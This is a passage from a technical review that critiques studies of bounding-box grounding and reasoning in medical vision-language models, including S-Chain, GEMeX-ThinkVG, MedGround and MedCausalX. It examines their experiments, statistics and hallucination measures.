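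Hao and colleagues' other method, which falls between a crop and a highlight, weakens the signal from patches outside the chosen regions. When they cut that signal to a tenth of its strength, accuracy on closed questions rose by 0.3 to 2.7 points for all six models on both sets of questions. This does not necessarily contradict the lost-context explanation, because they weakened the signal after the image encoder had mixed the patches. Patches inside the regions could therefore still carry information about their surroundings, whereas a crop removes the surroundings before encoding.

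How tightly the image is cropped may also matter. *CropVLM* (2025), a study of photographs containing text, found that a crop's IoU with the correct box did not predict whether the model would answer correctly. The crop's size and how much of the correct region it covered were together a better guide. After reinforcement learning, its cropping model drew larger boxes. A box with perfect IoU might therefore be too tight to make a good crop.

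Differences in models and scoring are harder to assess. In their oracle tests, Chen and colleagues used large commercial models, while Wu and colleagues used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues scored answers with matching rules that they hadn't checked against human judgment. But each group scored answers the same way with and without the box, so a difference in scoring is unlikely to turn a gain into a loss.

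The choice of questions could change the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues report one figure for all of SLAKE, including questions for which a box is irrelevant. If the box affected only the 589 questions that Chen and colleagues cropped, Qwen3-VL's 6.0-point gain in direct answering would be about 10.9 points on those questions.

### When the box gives away the answer

Coordinates can also reveal an answer without the image. Suppose the prompt for the earlier chest X-ray includes the box (700, 700, 880, 880) and asks which side the effusion is on. A model could tell from the numbers alone that it is on the right of the image, which is the patient's left. It could also compare the sizes of two organs by comparing their boxes.

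The results of Tascon-Morales and colleagues show that this kind of leak can be large. On all three datasets, the model did better with the region hidden than with only the region visible. They note that smaller regions in the retinal dataset often went with the answer "no", so the size of the hidden area was a clue. In the surgical images, the model could often recognize an instrument from the part outside the region.

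Wu and colleagues did not test whether the boxes leaked answers, which they could have done because some of SLAKE's questions are about position and size. Hao and colleagues also wrote boxes into the prompt, and their results give some reason to think that leaks are not the whole explanation. On questions from SLAKE and VQA-RAD, accuracy across their six models rose by an average of 3.9 points for symptoms, 2.7 for anatomy and 1.9 for measurement. If the models had simply been reading sizes from the coordinates, measurement questions should have gained the most. However, the prompt also named the organ in each box, which could answer some questions by itself.

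### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Chen and colleagues propose keeping the box fixed and varying how much of its surroundings the crop includes. That would show how much context the models need, but it would not explain why written boxes helped in the other study. A fuller experiment would give the same models the same SLAKE questions in each of these forms:

| What the model receives | Compare with | What the difference shows |
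|---|---|---|
| Full image, region outlined | Full image, no outline | Whether pointing out the region helps |
| Everything outside the region blacked out | Full image, region outlined | The cost of losing the surroundings |
| Region enlarged to fill the image | Everything outside the region blacked out | The effect of changing its size and position |
| Full image, correct box as text | Full image, random box as text | Whether the location matters |
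| Blank image, correct box as text | Blank image, no box | How much the coordinates give away |

The blank-image comparison matters most for interpreting Wu and colleagues' gains, and it requires no new annotations. Suppose the correct box raises accuracy from 72% to 78% with the real image. If it also raises accuracy from 45% to 50% with a blank image, most of the gain could come from the box leaking information about the answer. If accuracy with the blank image stays at 45%, the box is probably helping the model read the image. Running every condition with both direct answering and chain of thought would show whether reasoning really benefits more from the box.

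Small lesions need separate results because a correct box could help most with them. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of image encoders. Its smallest targets were calcifications, with a typical box of about 28 by 28 pixels, or 0.07% of the image. In one comparison, using only the patches inside the correct box instead of a summary of the whole image raised the AUC from 0.801 to 0.946. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

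The paper calls this an upper bound because a deployed system would not have the correct box. The bound may be too high, because the negative examples were random regions from images without calcifications, and the classifier could have partly learned where calcifications tend to occur. Still, the encoder had kept information about the lesion that was mostly lost in the summary of the whole image. Chen and colleagues' crops used SLAKE's organ-level boxes, so their losses don't show what would happen if a model kept the full image and also had the correct box for a lesion this small.

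## The S-Chain study: expert-drawn boxes in supervised training

In 2025, Le-Duc and colleagues trained one model in all four ways recommended earlier. They used S-Chain, their dataset of brain MRIs in which doctors attached boxes to the reasoning. The version trained with true boxes was the most accurate, but the version trained with boxes from other images achieved most of the same gain over reasoning without boxes.

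### What the doctors annotated

S-Chain contains 12,325 slices (single cross-sections of a scan) from 64 people, with 55 people in the training set and the other nine in the test set. Three doctors from different institutions chose the slices and annotated the signs of Alzheimer's disease. Each slice has four stages:

1. **Box:** the coordinates of regions that the disease tends to shrink, such as the area around the hippocampus.
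2. **Description:** a short note on what is visible there, such as "hippocampal shrinkage".
3. **Grade:** a score for the shrinkage on standard scales that run from 0 (none) to 3 or 4 (severe).
4. **Diagnosis:** no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia.

The doctors kept an annotation only if at least two of them agreed on it. The paper reports "100% inter-annotator agreement" for the remaining annotations, but the rule guarantees that figure. It would be more useful to know how often the doctors disagreed. The slices they dropped were probably the ambiguous ones, such as those with slight shrinkage, so a model may do worse on ordinary scans than on this test set.

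It's also unclear how many doctors read each slice. The paper estimates five minutes per slice and 600 hours of annotation by the three doctors. That allows 7,200 readings, fewer than one per slice, let alone three.

S-Chain's diagnoses are harder to explain. The scans come from OASIS, a public collection. Marcus, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS)*, report that it covers 416 people, of whom 70 had very mild dementia, 28 mild and two moderate. Yet S-Chain labels slices from 13 people as moderate dementia. It also gives some people different labels on different slices, although a dementia diagnosis applies to the whole person.

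In OASIS, clinicians rated dementia by interviewing the participant and someone who knew them, without using the scan. The S-Chain labels must therefore also reflect something else, perhaps how much brain shrinkage each slice shows. If so, a model that predicts these labels is partly grading shrinkage rather than diagnosing dementia.

### The training objective

Le-Duc and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. The model receives the image *I* and the diagnostic question *Q*, and learns to write all four stages in order as one text. With $y_t^*$ for the correct token at position *t*, the loss that training minimizes is

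$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t^* \mid I, Q, y_{<t}^*)$$

A correct token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the probability was 0.5.

This loss treats coordinates like any other text. If the correct left edge of a box is 118, a model that favors 120 gets the same loss as one that favors 300, as long as both give 118 the same probability. The loss also doesn't require the description to depend on the box.

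Training also differs from testing because the model learns to write the description using the doctors' box, but in the test it has to use its own, which is usually much worse.

### Gains over labels alone and over GPT-4.1's reasoning

Le-Duc and colleagues trained five models on the diagnoses alone and on all four stages. The table shows their accuracy on the final diagnosis.

| Model (2025) | Labels only | All four stages | Gain in points |
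|---|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med (medical) | 49.4% | 60.4% | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 46.8% | 55.7% | 8.9 |
| MedGemma (medical) | 45.9% | 59.4% | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% | 55.0% | 4.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5% | 53.4% | 2.9 |

Every model improved, but none became accurate. By comparison, answering "no dementia" for every slice would score 36.4%. Qwen2.5-VL's gain is hard to interpret because the version with reasoning trained for six passes through the data at a higher learning rate, while the label-only version trained for three.

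Moderate dementia accounts for 13% of the training slices but 36% of the test slices, so a model could gain several points just by learning to give that diagnosis more often. Results for each diagnosis would show whether this happened.

The group also trained models on reasoning written by GPT-4.1, and reports that the doctors' annotations gave 4–5% higher accuracy. GPT-4.1 had worked backward. It received the correct diagnosis first, then produced a box, a description to go with the box, and a grade to go with the description. Its boxes were often missing or misplaced, and models trained on them localized badly:

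| Model and training data | Mean IoU | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med, GPT-4.1 | 4.3% | 17.9 | 73.7 |
| ExGra-Med, doctors | 25.3% | 28.4 | 77.7 |
| LLaVA-Med, GPT-4.1 | 4.2% | 17.9 | 73.6 |
| LLaVA-Med, doctors | 23.3% | 27.3 | 41.1 METEOR; 77.4 BERTScore |

(METEOR is another measure of text similarity, on which LLaVA-Med scored 38.2 after training on GPT-4.1's text.)

The text scores are biased toward the doctors' data because the doctors also wrote the reference descriptions. The comparison also can't show what the boxes contributed, since the boxes, descriptions and grades all changed together.

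A mean IoU of 25% is hard to judge without a fixed-box baseline for the same images, which the paper doesn't give. (The 25% is at least higher than the 14.0% that MedSIGHT reached on S-Chain images without training on them.)

### Most of the gain came with the wrong boxes

In the most informative experiment, reported in an appendix to the paper, Le-Duc and colleagues trained ExGra-Med twice more, once with the boxes removed and once with boxes from other images. Both times, they kept each slice's own description, grade and diagnosis.

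| Training of ExGra-Med (2025) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 49.4% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning, no boxes | 44.4% | 41.8% |
| Reasoning, shuffled boxes | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Reasoning, true boxes | 60.4% | 59.6% |

Accuracy was 5 points lower with reasoning but no boxes than with no reasoning. Adding the true boxes to the reasoning raised accuracy by 16 points, while adding shuffled boxes raised it by 11, so only 5 points of the gain depended on the boxes belonging to the image.

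The paper concludes that accurate boxes play a critical role, and the 5-point drop from true to shuffled boxes suggests the same. However, the gain from no boxes to true boxes is three times as large, so comparing only those two results would overstate the effect of location.

One possible reason the wrong boxes helped so much is that they were close to the right ones. As with chest X-rays, a box from another person's image may land near the right place, especially since the doctors boxed the same few regions in everyone. Suppose a box is 60 pixels square and its replacement is 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The IoU is 0.29, slightly better than the trained model's own average. If the wrong boxes were roughly in the right place, some of the 11 points would reflect approximate location, and the 5 points would understate what location contributes.

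This explanation is limited because the slices show the brain from the front, the side and above, and a box from a side view will often miss its target in a front view. The appendix doesn't report how much the shuffled boxes overlapped the true ones, so it's unclear how much of the gain the explanation accounts for.

The format itself may also have helped. Writing coordinates gives the model more computation before it writes a description, and Valmeekam and colleagues found that even reasoning steps from the wrong maze could be useful. The results from training on GPT-4.1's data fit this explanation. If the 4–5% difference holds for ExGra-Med, the version trained on GPT-4.1's reasoning, with a mean IoU of only 4.3%, scored about 55–56%, almost the same as the shuffled-box version.

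A third possibility is that the no-box version did unusually badly, perhaps by chance. The paper gives only one score for each version, and Chen and colleagues saw a 3-point change from the random seed alone. Le-Duc and colleagues ran the no-box and shuffled-box versions only on ExGra-Med, so the results don't show whether the other four models would follow the same pattern.

Another experiment in the paper shows that accuracy can change by about 5 points without any new information about the image. The group added medical reference passages to the model's input. They chose the passages by the diagnostic question, not the image, so every slice apparently got the same ones, and they couldn't contain information about a particular patient's brain. Adding them to the four-stage training changed accuracy by between −2.7 points (MedGemma) and +5.8 points (Qwen2.5-VL), though general medical knowledge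 may have helped.

### Supplying the correct box and description

The group then gave the trained ExGra-Med some of the correct stages at test time and let it write the rest.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Correct box, as coordinates | 62% |
| Correct box and description | 99% |
| Correct box, description and grade | 99% |

Replacing the model's poor boxes with perfect ones added only 2 points. The model was therefore limited more by how it used the boxes than by where it placed them, which fits its weak use of coordinates noted earlier.

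A version of the model trained with the box drawn on the image scored 73% when given the correct box, compared with 62% for written coordinates. It scored only 61% when it had to find the region itself, so the improvement depends on having an expert's box for every new scan, which a working system would not have.

As in the earlier tests with correct boxes, the boxes could also reveal part of the answer, for example if doctors drew larger boxes, or more of them, on badly shrunken brains.

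Le-Duc and colleagues interpret the jump to 99%, the paper's most striking result, as evidence that diagnosis becomes almost trivial once the reasoning is correct. A less favorable explanation is that the descriptions nearly state the label. In one example on their project page, the doctors' description is "no atrophy" (no shrinkage), and a model needs very little medical knowledge to infer "no dementia" from that.

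The origin of the scans makes this explanation more likely. Marcus and colleagues accepted older people without dementia whose brains showed mild shrinkage typical of their age, so a description of the scan alone should not predict a clinical diagnosis 99% of the time. It could do so if the S-Chain label summarizes the visible shrinkage, or if the doctors knew the diagnosis when they wrote the description. Giving the descriptions to a text-only model would test this. If that model also scored close to 99%, the last stage would do little more than restate the second.

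Even with the correct box, the model got 38% of the diagnoses wrong when it wrote its own description. If it follows its own descriptions as closely as it follows the doctors', well over a third of them pointed to the wrong diagnosis.

### Training the description to match the region

To strengthen the link between box and description, Le-Duc and colleagues added two terms to the loss. The first compares the model's internal vector for the description, *c*, with the vectors of the image patches, *v*. With *R* for the patches inside the doctors' box and $\bar{R}$ for those outside it,

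$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\Bigl(0,\; m + \frac{1}{|\bar{R}|}\sum_{j \in \bar{R}} \cos(c, v_j) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \cos(c, v_i)\Bigr)$$

The cosine measures how similar two vectors are, and *m* is the margin by which the description's average similarity to patches inside the box should exceed its average similarity to those outside. If *m* is 0.2 and the averages are 0.5 inside and 0.4 outside, the loss is 0.1. It falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.2.

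The second term pulls together the vectors of descriptions with the same diagnosis and pushes apart those with different diagnoses. Further training with both terms raised accuracy from 60.4% to 62.5%, a net gain of about 32 correctly classified slices.

This is weak evidence that better grounding was responsible. The second term uses the diagnosis but not the box, so it could improve accuracy without changing grounding. The extra training could also have improved accuracy. Training with each term separately, and for the same amount with neither, would distinguish these explanations. The region-masking tests described earlier would still be necessary, because a description's vector can resemble the right patches even if the model would write the same words without those patches.

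### How much nine patients can show

The test set has 1,542 slices from nine people, so the average patient contributes about 171 slices, or 11% of the set. If a model misread every slice from one such patient and then learned to read them all correctly, it would gain 11 points, as much as ExGra-Med gained from the entire four-stage training.

Many of the slices are probably near-duplicates. The annotation guide specifies four or five slices for each of three brain regions, or about 15 in total. Even with several viewing directions, reaching 171 seems to require repeated images. According to OASIS's *Cross-Sectional Data Across the Adult Lifespan* (2007), the collection includes three or four scans of each person from the same session, so some test slices may show the same part of the same brain.

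The design effect measures how much this repetition reduces the information in a sample. With *m* slices per patient and a correlation of *ρ* between results for the same patient, it is

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If *ρ* is 0, slices from one patient are as independent as slices from different patients. If it is 1, the model gets all of a patient's slices right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of slices by *D* gives the number of independent slices that would carry the same information.

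S-Chain's correlation is unknown, but results from other tests suggest a plausible range. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for questions that share a text. His figures imply correlations of roughly 0.1 on one reading test and 0.5 on another. The table applies both values to S-Chain. Its last column assumes that on 25% of the slices, one of the two models (true-box or shuffled-box) is right and the other is wrong.

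| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent slices | 95% interval for the true-box accuracy (60.4%) | 95% interval for the 5-point gain over shuffled boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,542 | 58.0% to 62.8% | 2.5 to 7.5 points |
| 0.1 | 18 | 86 | 50.0% to 70.8% | −5.5 to 15.5 points |
| 0.5 | 86 | 18 | 37.7% to 83.1% | −18 to 28 points |

The 5-point gain would be convincing if the slices were independent, but with a correlation of 0.1 it could easily be chance. The correlation may be lower for the gain than for accuracy, because a patient who is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the two are compared. But under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.02 is enough for the interval to include zero.

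The 11-point gain from adding shuffled boxes is better supported but still uncertain. If those two models also differ on 25% of the slices, the interval is about 1 to 21 points at a correlation of 0.1 and includes zero at a correlation of 0.5.

Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow, because they rely on an approximation that needs many independent patients, and there are only nine. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals can fail on small test sets with grouped questions, and favors a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model with a separate baseline for each group, which could compare all four versions of ExGra-Med at once, though neither method can make up for having so few patients.

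A simpler check is to count the patients on whom the true-box version did better. If boxes made no difference, either version would be equally likely to do better on each patient. A split at least as uneven as seven to two would then occur 18% of the time, so a lead on seven of the nine patients would be unremarkable. A lead on eight would be fairly strong evidence that boxes make a difference, since a split at least that uneven would occur only 4% of the time. The paper doesn't give results by patient, but anyone with the models' answers could calculate them.

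Future studies could get much more information from the same number of annotations by drawing slices from more people. If the 1,542 test slices came from 100 people, about 15 each, a correlation of 0.1 between slices from the same person would make them equivalent to about 630 independent slices instead of 86.

### No count of fabricated findings

Le-Duc and colleagues report no hallucination rate for any version of any model. Their evidence that the training reduces hallucinations consists of selected pictures. In one, GPT-4.1 describes a lesion outside the brain tissue where the doctors saw no shrinkage. GPT-4.1 very likely made up the lesion, since OASIS excluded people with large lesions or tumors. But this error is in training data that GPT-4.1 wrote, so it doesn't show how often a model trained on the doctors' boxes invents findings.

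The dataset already has the labels needed for a basic count of fabricated findings. The test set has 562 slices labeled as showing no dementia. Wherever the doctors graded the shrinkage as 0, a description or grade that reports shrinkage is a fabrication. Counting these fabrications for the no-box, shuffled-box and true-box versions, along with the real shrinkage each version missed, would test the claim directly. The fabrication count would cover only invented shrinkage, and with nine patients its margins of error would be as wide as those of the accuracy scores.

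## Results from other models trained to localize and reason

S-Chain's supervised training could penalize a slightly misplaced box as much as one on the wrong side of the brain. Reinforcement learning can instead score a box by its overlap with the expert's. Some developers have trained models this way, and others have built new training data that links reasoning to regions. Most report better boxes, more accurate answers or both. However, they rarely tested whether the boxes improved the answers, and a count of fabricated findings is available for only one of the seven systems below.

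### How a reward can cover boxes

The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several outputs for the same question, and a program scores each one. Training then makes outputs that scored above the group's average more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of output *i*, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, the strength of this push is the output's advantage:

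$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Suppose a model answers the earlier question about a pleural effusion four times. Each output earns one point for a readable format, one for the correct answer, and one for a box whose IoU with the expert's box is at least 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Output | Format | Answer | Box | Total | Advantage |
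|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, good box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 |
| Correct answer, box on the wrong side | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, good box | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, box on the wrong side | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |

The output with a good box and a wrong answer scores exactly the average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. On a harder question, the other three outputs might all have wrong answers and bad boxes and score 1 each. The average would then be 1.25, and the output with the good box would have an advantage of +1.73. Because the advantage applies to the whole output, training would reinforce the wrong answer along with the box.

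The scores also don't measure most of the reasoning. If the best output in the table had added that the heart was enlarged, it would still have earned all three points. A reward like this can improve a model's boxes without discouraging fabricated findings.

### Boxed reasoning about chest X-rays

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward in *GEMeX-ThinkVG* to train a model that cites boxes as it reasons. They later renamed their dataset GEMeX-RMCoT, and the figures here come from the first release. The dataset builds on *GEMeX*, which has about 1.6 million questions on 151,025 chest X-rays and includes a short explanation and a location with each answer.

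GEMeX also includes reports that link each sentence to an anatomical region. The team gave DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, a report, a question and the correct answer, and prompted it to write out its reasoning with boxes as if it were looking at the X-ray. DeepSeek-R1 then labeled its own reasoning as trustworthy or not, and three other models checked it. The team kept only reasoning that passed every check, which left 206,071 examples on 21,994 images.

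A radiologist inspected 800 examples and found no clinically inconsistent reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1 worked from the reports without the images, so anything missing from a report would also be missing from its reasoning. The boxes mark anatomical regions to examine, such as both lungs, rather than lesions.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this reasoning and then applied GRPO with eight outputs per question. An output earned one point for a correct answer and another if it had the right number of boxes and their mean IoU was above 0.75. That threshold is strict for small targets. A box of the right size around a 60-pixel nodule would fail if it were shifted sideways by more than about 8 pixels, while a box around a lung 300 pixels wide could be off by about 43. The reward covered the boxes given with the final answer, not those in the reasoning steps.

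The test set has 3,960 questions about 300 images. The table shows averages over its four types of question.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | Accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 17.0% |
| About 200,000 original GEMeX examples | 79.8% | 58.4% |
| The same questions, with boxed reasoning | 83.0% | 58.9% |
| Boxed reasoning, then GRPO | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| All 1.59 million original GEMeX examples | 84.3% | 63.3% |

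Reasoning with bounding boxes raised answer accuracy by 3.2 points but hardly changed the final boxes. More than half of the gain came from closed questions, where accuracy rose from 79.9% to 87.1%. GRPO then added about 3 points to both answer accuracy and the box score, and the resulting model answered more accurately than one trained on eight times as many original examples.

These results don't show what the boxes contributed. The original examples already included a box with each answer, and the group did not train a version with the same reasoning and no coordinates. The 3.2 points could therefore come from the written reasoning alone. The group also did not try GRPO with only the answer reward, which would have shown whether rewarding boxes improves answers.

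The group also reworded closed questions, for example by changing "abnormal" to "normal" and adjusting the correct answer. Over three rounds, accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 83.1% for the model trained on the original examples and from 86.6% to 88.4% for the one trained on boxed reasoning. The second model seems to depend less on a question's exact wording, although training on text-only reasoning might have had the same effect.

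### Similar gains without boxes

The reasoning steps in *Step-CoT* (Fan, Ou and colleagues, 2026) have no boxes, which is a reason to take that explanation seriously. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to turn reports from 10,068 chest X-ray studies into answers to seven questions, which lead from whether anything looks abnormal to a diagnosis. One question is where the abnormality is, but the supplement lists six broad categories as the options, such as "Lower lobes". If the X-ray is normal, the later answers are "N/A", so a model doesn't have to give a location for a finding that isn't there.

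Training on these steps raised the diagnostic accuracy of six models by 3.8 to 9.3 points. The models also improved by 5.2 to 7.3 points on 985 images from another dataset, ChestX-ray8, without further training. All of these gains exceed the 3.2 points from boxed reasoning on GEMeX, but the comparison is loose because Fan and colleagues used older models and asked them to choose from a short list of diagnoses.

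Accuracy also overstates performance on this dataset because more than half of the cases are normal. BiomedCLIP's accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.1%, but its sensitivity, the share of cases of each condition that it caught, rose only from 19.4% to 21.7%.

Fan and colleagues also compared their model with clinicians on 200 cases. The model chose the right diagnosis 79.8% of the time and the clinicians 73.1%. The correct answers came from the same process that produced the model's training data, which gave the model an advantage.

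Their data could support a direct test of boxes, because 3,230 of the studies come from PadChest-GR, which includes boxes for findings. Adding those boxes to the location step, and changing nothing else, would show whether coordinates work better than a broad location in words.

### Using boxes that the model never cites

*MedCLM* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses boxes to create reasoning data, although the finished model doesn't output coordinates. It starts from datasets in which experts have drawn boxes around lesions. A segmentation model outlines the organs, and a program matches each lesion to an organ to produce a sentence such as "There is a nodule in the right lung." A medical VLM then uses the image and the sentence to write a question, an answer and a short rationale.

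The matching step could assign small lesions to the wrong organ because it picks the organ whose outline has the highest IoU with the box. The 60-pixel nodule in the earlier example has an IoU of only 0.02 with the lung around it. If a tenth of its box also overlaps a neighboring structure of 4,000 pixels, the IoU with that structure is 0.05, and the program would assign the nodule to that structure. Choosing the organ that contains the largest share of the box would avoid this mistake.

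Every generated example also starts from a real lesion, so this process doesn't train the model to report no findings when an image is healthy.

Training gradually removes the boxes. In the easy stage, the box is visible on the image. In the medium stage it is hidden, but the training loss still pulls the model's attention toward that area. A hard stage trains on answers alone. (Another method, *V2T-CoT* (2025), also directs attention to regions, which it locates automatically.)

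| Training of ViP-LLaVA 7B (2025) | VQA-RAD, open | VQA-RAD, closed | SLAKE, open | SLAKE, closed | PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy stage only | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 59.3% |
| Easy and medium, no organ names | 88.6% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 92.5% | 60.0% |
| Easy and medium | 90.4% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 61.2% |
| Easy, medium and hard | 89.8% | 96.3% | 92.5% | 93.6% | 60.4% |

Adding the medium stage raised scores by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Naming the organ in the training text raised them by a similar amount (0.8 to 1.8 points), although it added only text. The hard stage slightly improved scores on SLAKE and lowered them on the other two datasets. Kim and colleagues did not train a version without boxes, so the total effect of the boxes is unknown.

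Kim and colleagues suggest that their training reduces unsupported responses, but they did not count such responses. One of their examples shows why a count is necessary. When asked to describe a chest X-ray, the model wrote that fluid in the lungs was "unchanged from prior studies" and that a partial lung collapse had slightly improved on one side. The radiologist's reference report is similar, but the radiologist could compare the image with earlier ones. The model apparently had only one X-ray, so it could not have seen any change. Kim and colleagues call the output clinically faithful, and it would also score well on text similarity to the reference report.

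### When localization is the whole task

The clearest gains come from models whose only task is to draw a box. *MedGround-R1* trains a model to locate the finding described by a phrase from a report. Its GRPO rewards are for a readable format, an IoU above 0.5 with the expert's box, and similarity between the contents of the box and the phrase. A separate model, MedCLIP, measures this similarity by converting the cropped region and the phrase into vectors and comparing them.

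The experiments on MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with phrases matched to bounding boxes, include a comparison of Chain-of-Box prompting with text-only reasoning. The model reasons before drawing its final box in both versions, but with the Chain-of-Box prompt it also writes coordinates after each region it mentions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL on MS-CXR (2025) | Mean IoU | Accuracy at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
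| Supervised, 1,000 steps | 68.7% | 74.2% |
| Supervised, 3,000 steps | 56.3% | 67.5% |
| GRPO with text-only reasoning, 5,000 steps | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| GRPO with Chain-of-Box, 5,000 steps | 79.0% | 83.1% |

Chain-of-Box added 1.4 points of IoU and 2.0 points of accuracy. Both gains are small compared with the effect of reinforcement learning, and sampling eight outputs per question instead of four raised IoU slightly more, by 1.8 points. The dataset has only 890 phrases after filtering. If a fifth of them were in the test set, a 2-point gain in accuracy would amount to about four phrases.

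Of the three rewards, the one for matching the box's contents to the phrase comes closest to checking whether a description is true. It seems to have helped, since removing it lowered the mean IoU from 79.0% to 72.1%. But removing the overlap reward lowered the mean IoU to 2.7%, so MedCLIP's similarity score evidently can't replace an expert's box. A similar score may also be unreliable for detecting fabricated descriptions.

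Better training data can also improve localization. *MedGround* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converted experts' outlines of lesions, organs and cells from eight public datasets into boxes. A VLM then wrote a description of one or more of the boxed targets in each image. A program rejected descriptions that contradicted the outline, such as "large" for a small lesion, and another VLM checked the rest against the image. This process produced 35,480 examples.

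Even after these checks, human annotators accepted only 78% of the test examples they reviewed. Most of the rejected descriptions were ambiguous, often because several similar cells in the image fit them. The group tested its models only on accepted examples but trained them on the unfiltered set, which probably has a similar share of flawed descriptions.

After training, Qwen3-VL-8B's localization score rose from 21.0 to 81.0 on fetal ultrasound and from 11.1 to 30.1 on lung CT scans, but it did not improve on one of the cell datasets (13.6 to 13.5). Ultrasound makes up 60% of the training images, which may explain part of the difference between datasets. Some of the paper's larger gains should be interpreted cautiously. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 0.1 to 77.1 on the same ultrasound images, but the near-zero starting score may reflect a mismatched coordinate format.

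Detailed descriptions helped most when an image contained more than one target. Zhang and colleagues compared training on these descriptions with training on plain labels such as "lesion". For images with two targets, they gave credit only if a model located both. On fetal ultrasound, InternVL3.5 scored 15.2% after training on labels and 79.2% after training on descriptions. Qwen3-VL-8B improved less, from 45.3% to 53.5%. The test questions used the same style of description as the training data, which favored the models trained on descriptions.

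Neither project tested whether better localization reduces fabricated findings. In both, every phrase or description had a target in the image, so the models never had to recognize that a finding was absent.

### When the answer and the box agree

Wu and colleagues, who built the photograph dataset MM-GCoT, used a consistency score to measure how often a model's answer and box agree:

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{\text{both correct}}{\text{both correct} + \text{only answer correct} + \text{only box correct}}$$

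The score leaves out questions on which both the answer and the box were wrong. If a model gets both right on 50 questions, only the answer right on 20, and only the box right on 10, its consistency is 50/80, or 62.5%.

The group tested 12 general models on 994 questions and then trained two LLaVA models on MM-GCoT. The existing models in the table gave an answer and then a bounding box, while the trained models wrote reasoning with bounding boxes before answering.

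| Model (2025) | Answer accuracy | Box accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8% | 39.6% | 39.0% |
| LLaVA-7B | 70.0% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA-7B, trained on MM-GCoT | 74.5% | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA-13B | 70.6% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| LLaVA-13B, trained on MM-GCoT | 76.4% | 67.1% | 61.8% |

Training raised LLaVA-7B's consistency by 48 points, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that grounded reasoning reduces hallucination. The text of their paper gives the increase as 55.7 points, which doesn't match the paper's own averages.

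Most of the increase in consistency would have happened even if correct boxes were unrelated to correct answers, because boxes that are right more often coincide with right answers more often by chance. By chance alone, LLaVA-7B's accuracies would give a consistency of about 10% before training and 52% after it. The actual score after training was only 6 points higher. On questions that ask whether a description is correct, the trained model's consistency was 56.9%, almost exactly the 57.0% expected by chance.

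The consistency score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model uses its boxes, unless researchers compare it with the level expected by chance. The 4.5-point rise in answer accuracy may also have other causes. The group replaced part of LLaVA's usual training data with MM-GCoT examples, so the model had practiced the kinds of question in the test, and there was no version with text-only reasoning to compare it with.

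Drawing the box first did not improve the answers of models without this training. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to give its box before its answer, its box accuracy rose from 64.3% to 72.6%, but its answer accuracy fell from 73.1% to 52.0%.

### A lower hallucination rate

*When Models Learn to Ask Why* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant result, a lower rate of fabricated findings in a medical model that draws boxes around its evidence. The model, MedCausalX, drafts its reasoning with bounding boxes, then checks and corrects the draft. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, trained it on pairs of flawed and corrected reasoning, and then applied GRPO.

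The hallucination rate here is the share of things mentioned in the output that are absent from the image and the reference answer. The table shows averages over SLAKE, VQA-RAD, PathVQA and PMC-VQA.

| Model (March 2026) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9% | 65.0% |
| MedCoT (text reasoning) | 76.6% | 51.8% |
| Med-R1 (text reasoning) | 78.4% | 48.5% |
| MedVLM-R1 (text reasoning) | 79.1% | 47.1% |
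| MedCausalX | 81.2% | 36.4% |

MedCausalX was only 2.1 points more accurate than MedVLM-R1, but its hallucination rate was 10.7 points lower. The difference was similar on all four datasets, and the researchers used the same 32-billion-parameter base model for Med-R1 and MedVLM-R1. This is encouraging evidence for the system as a whole.

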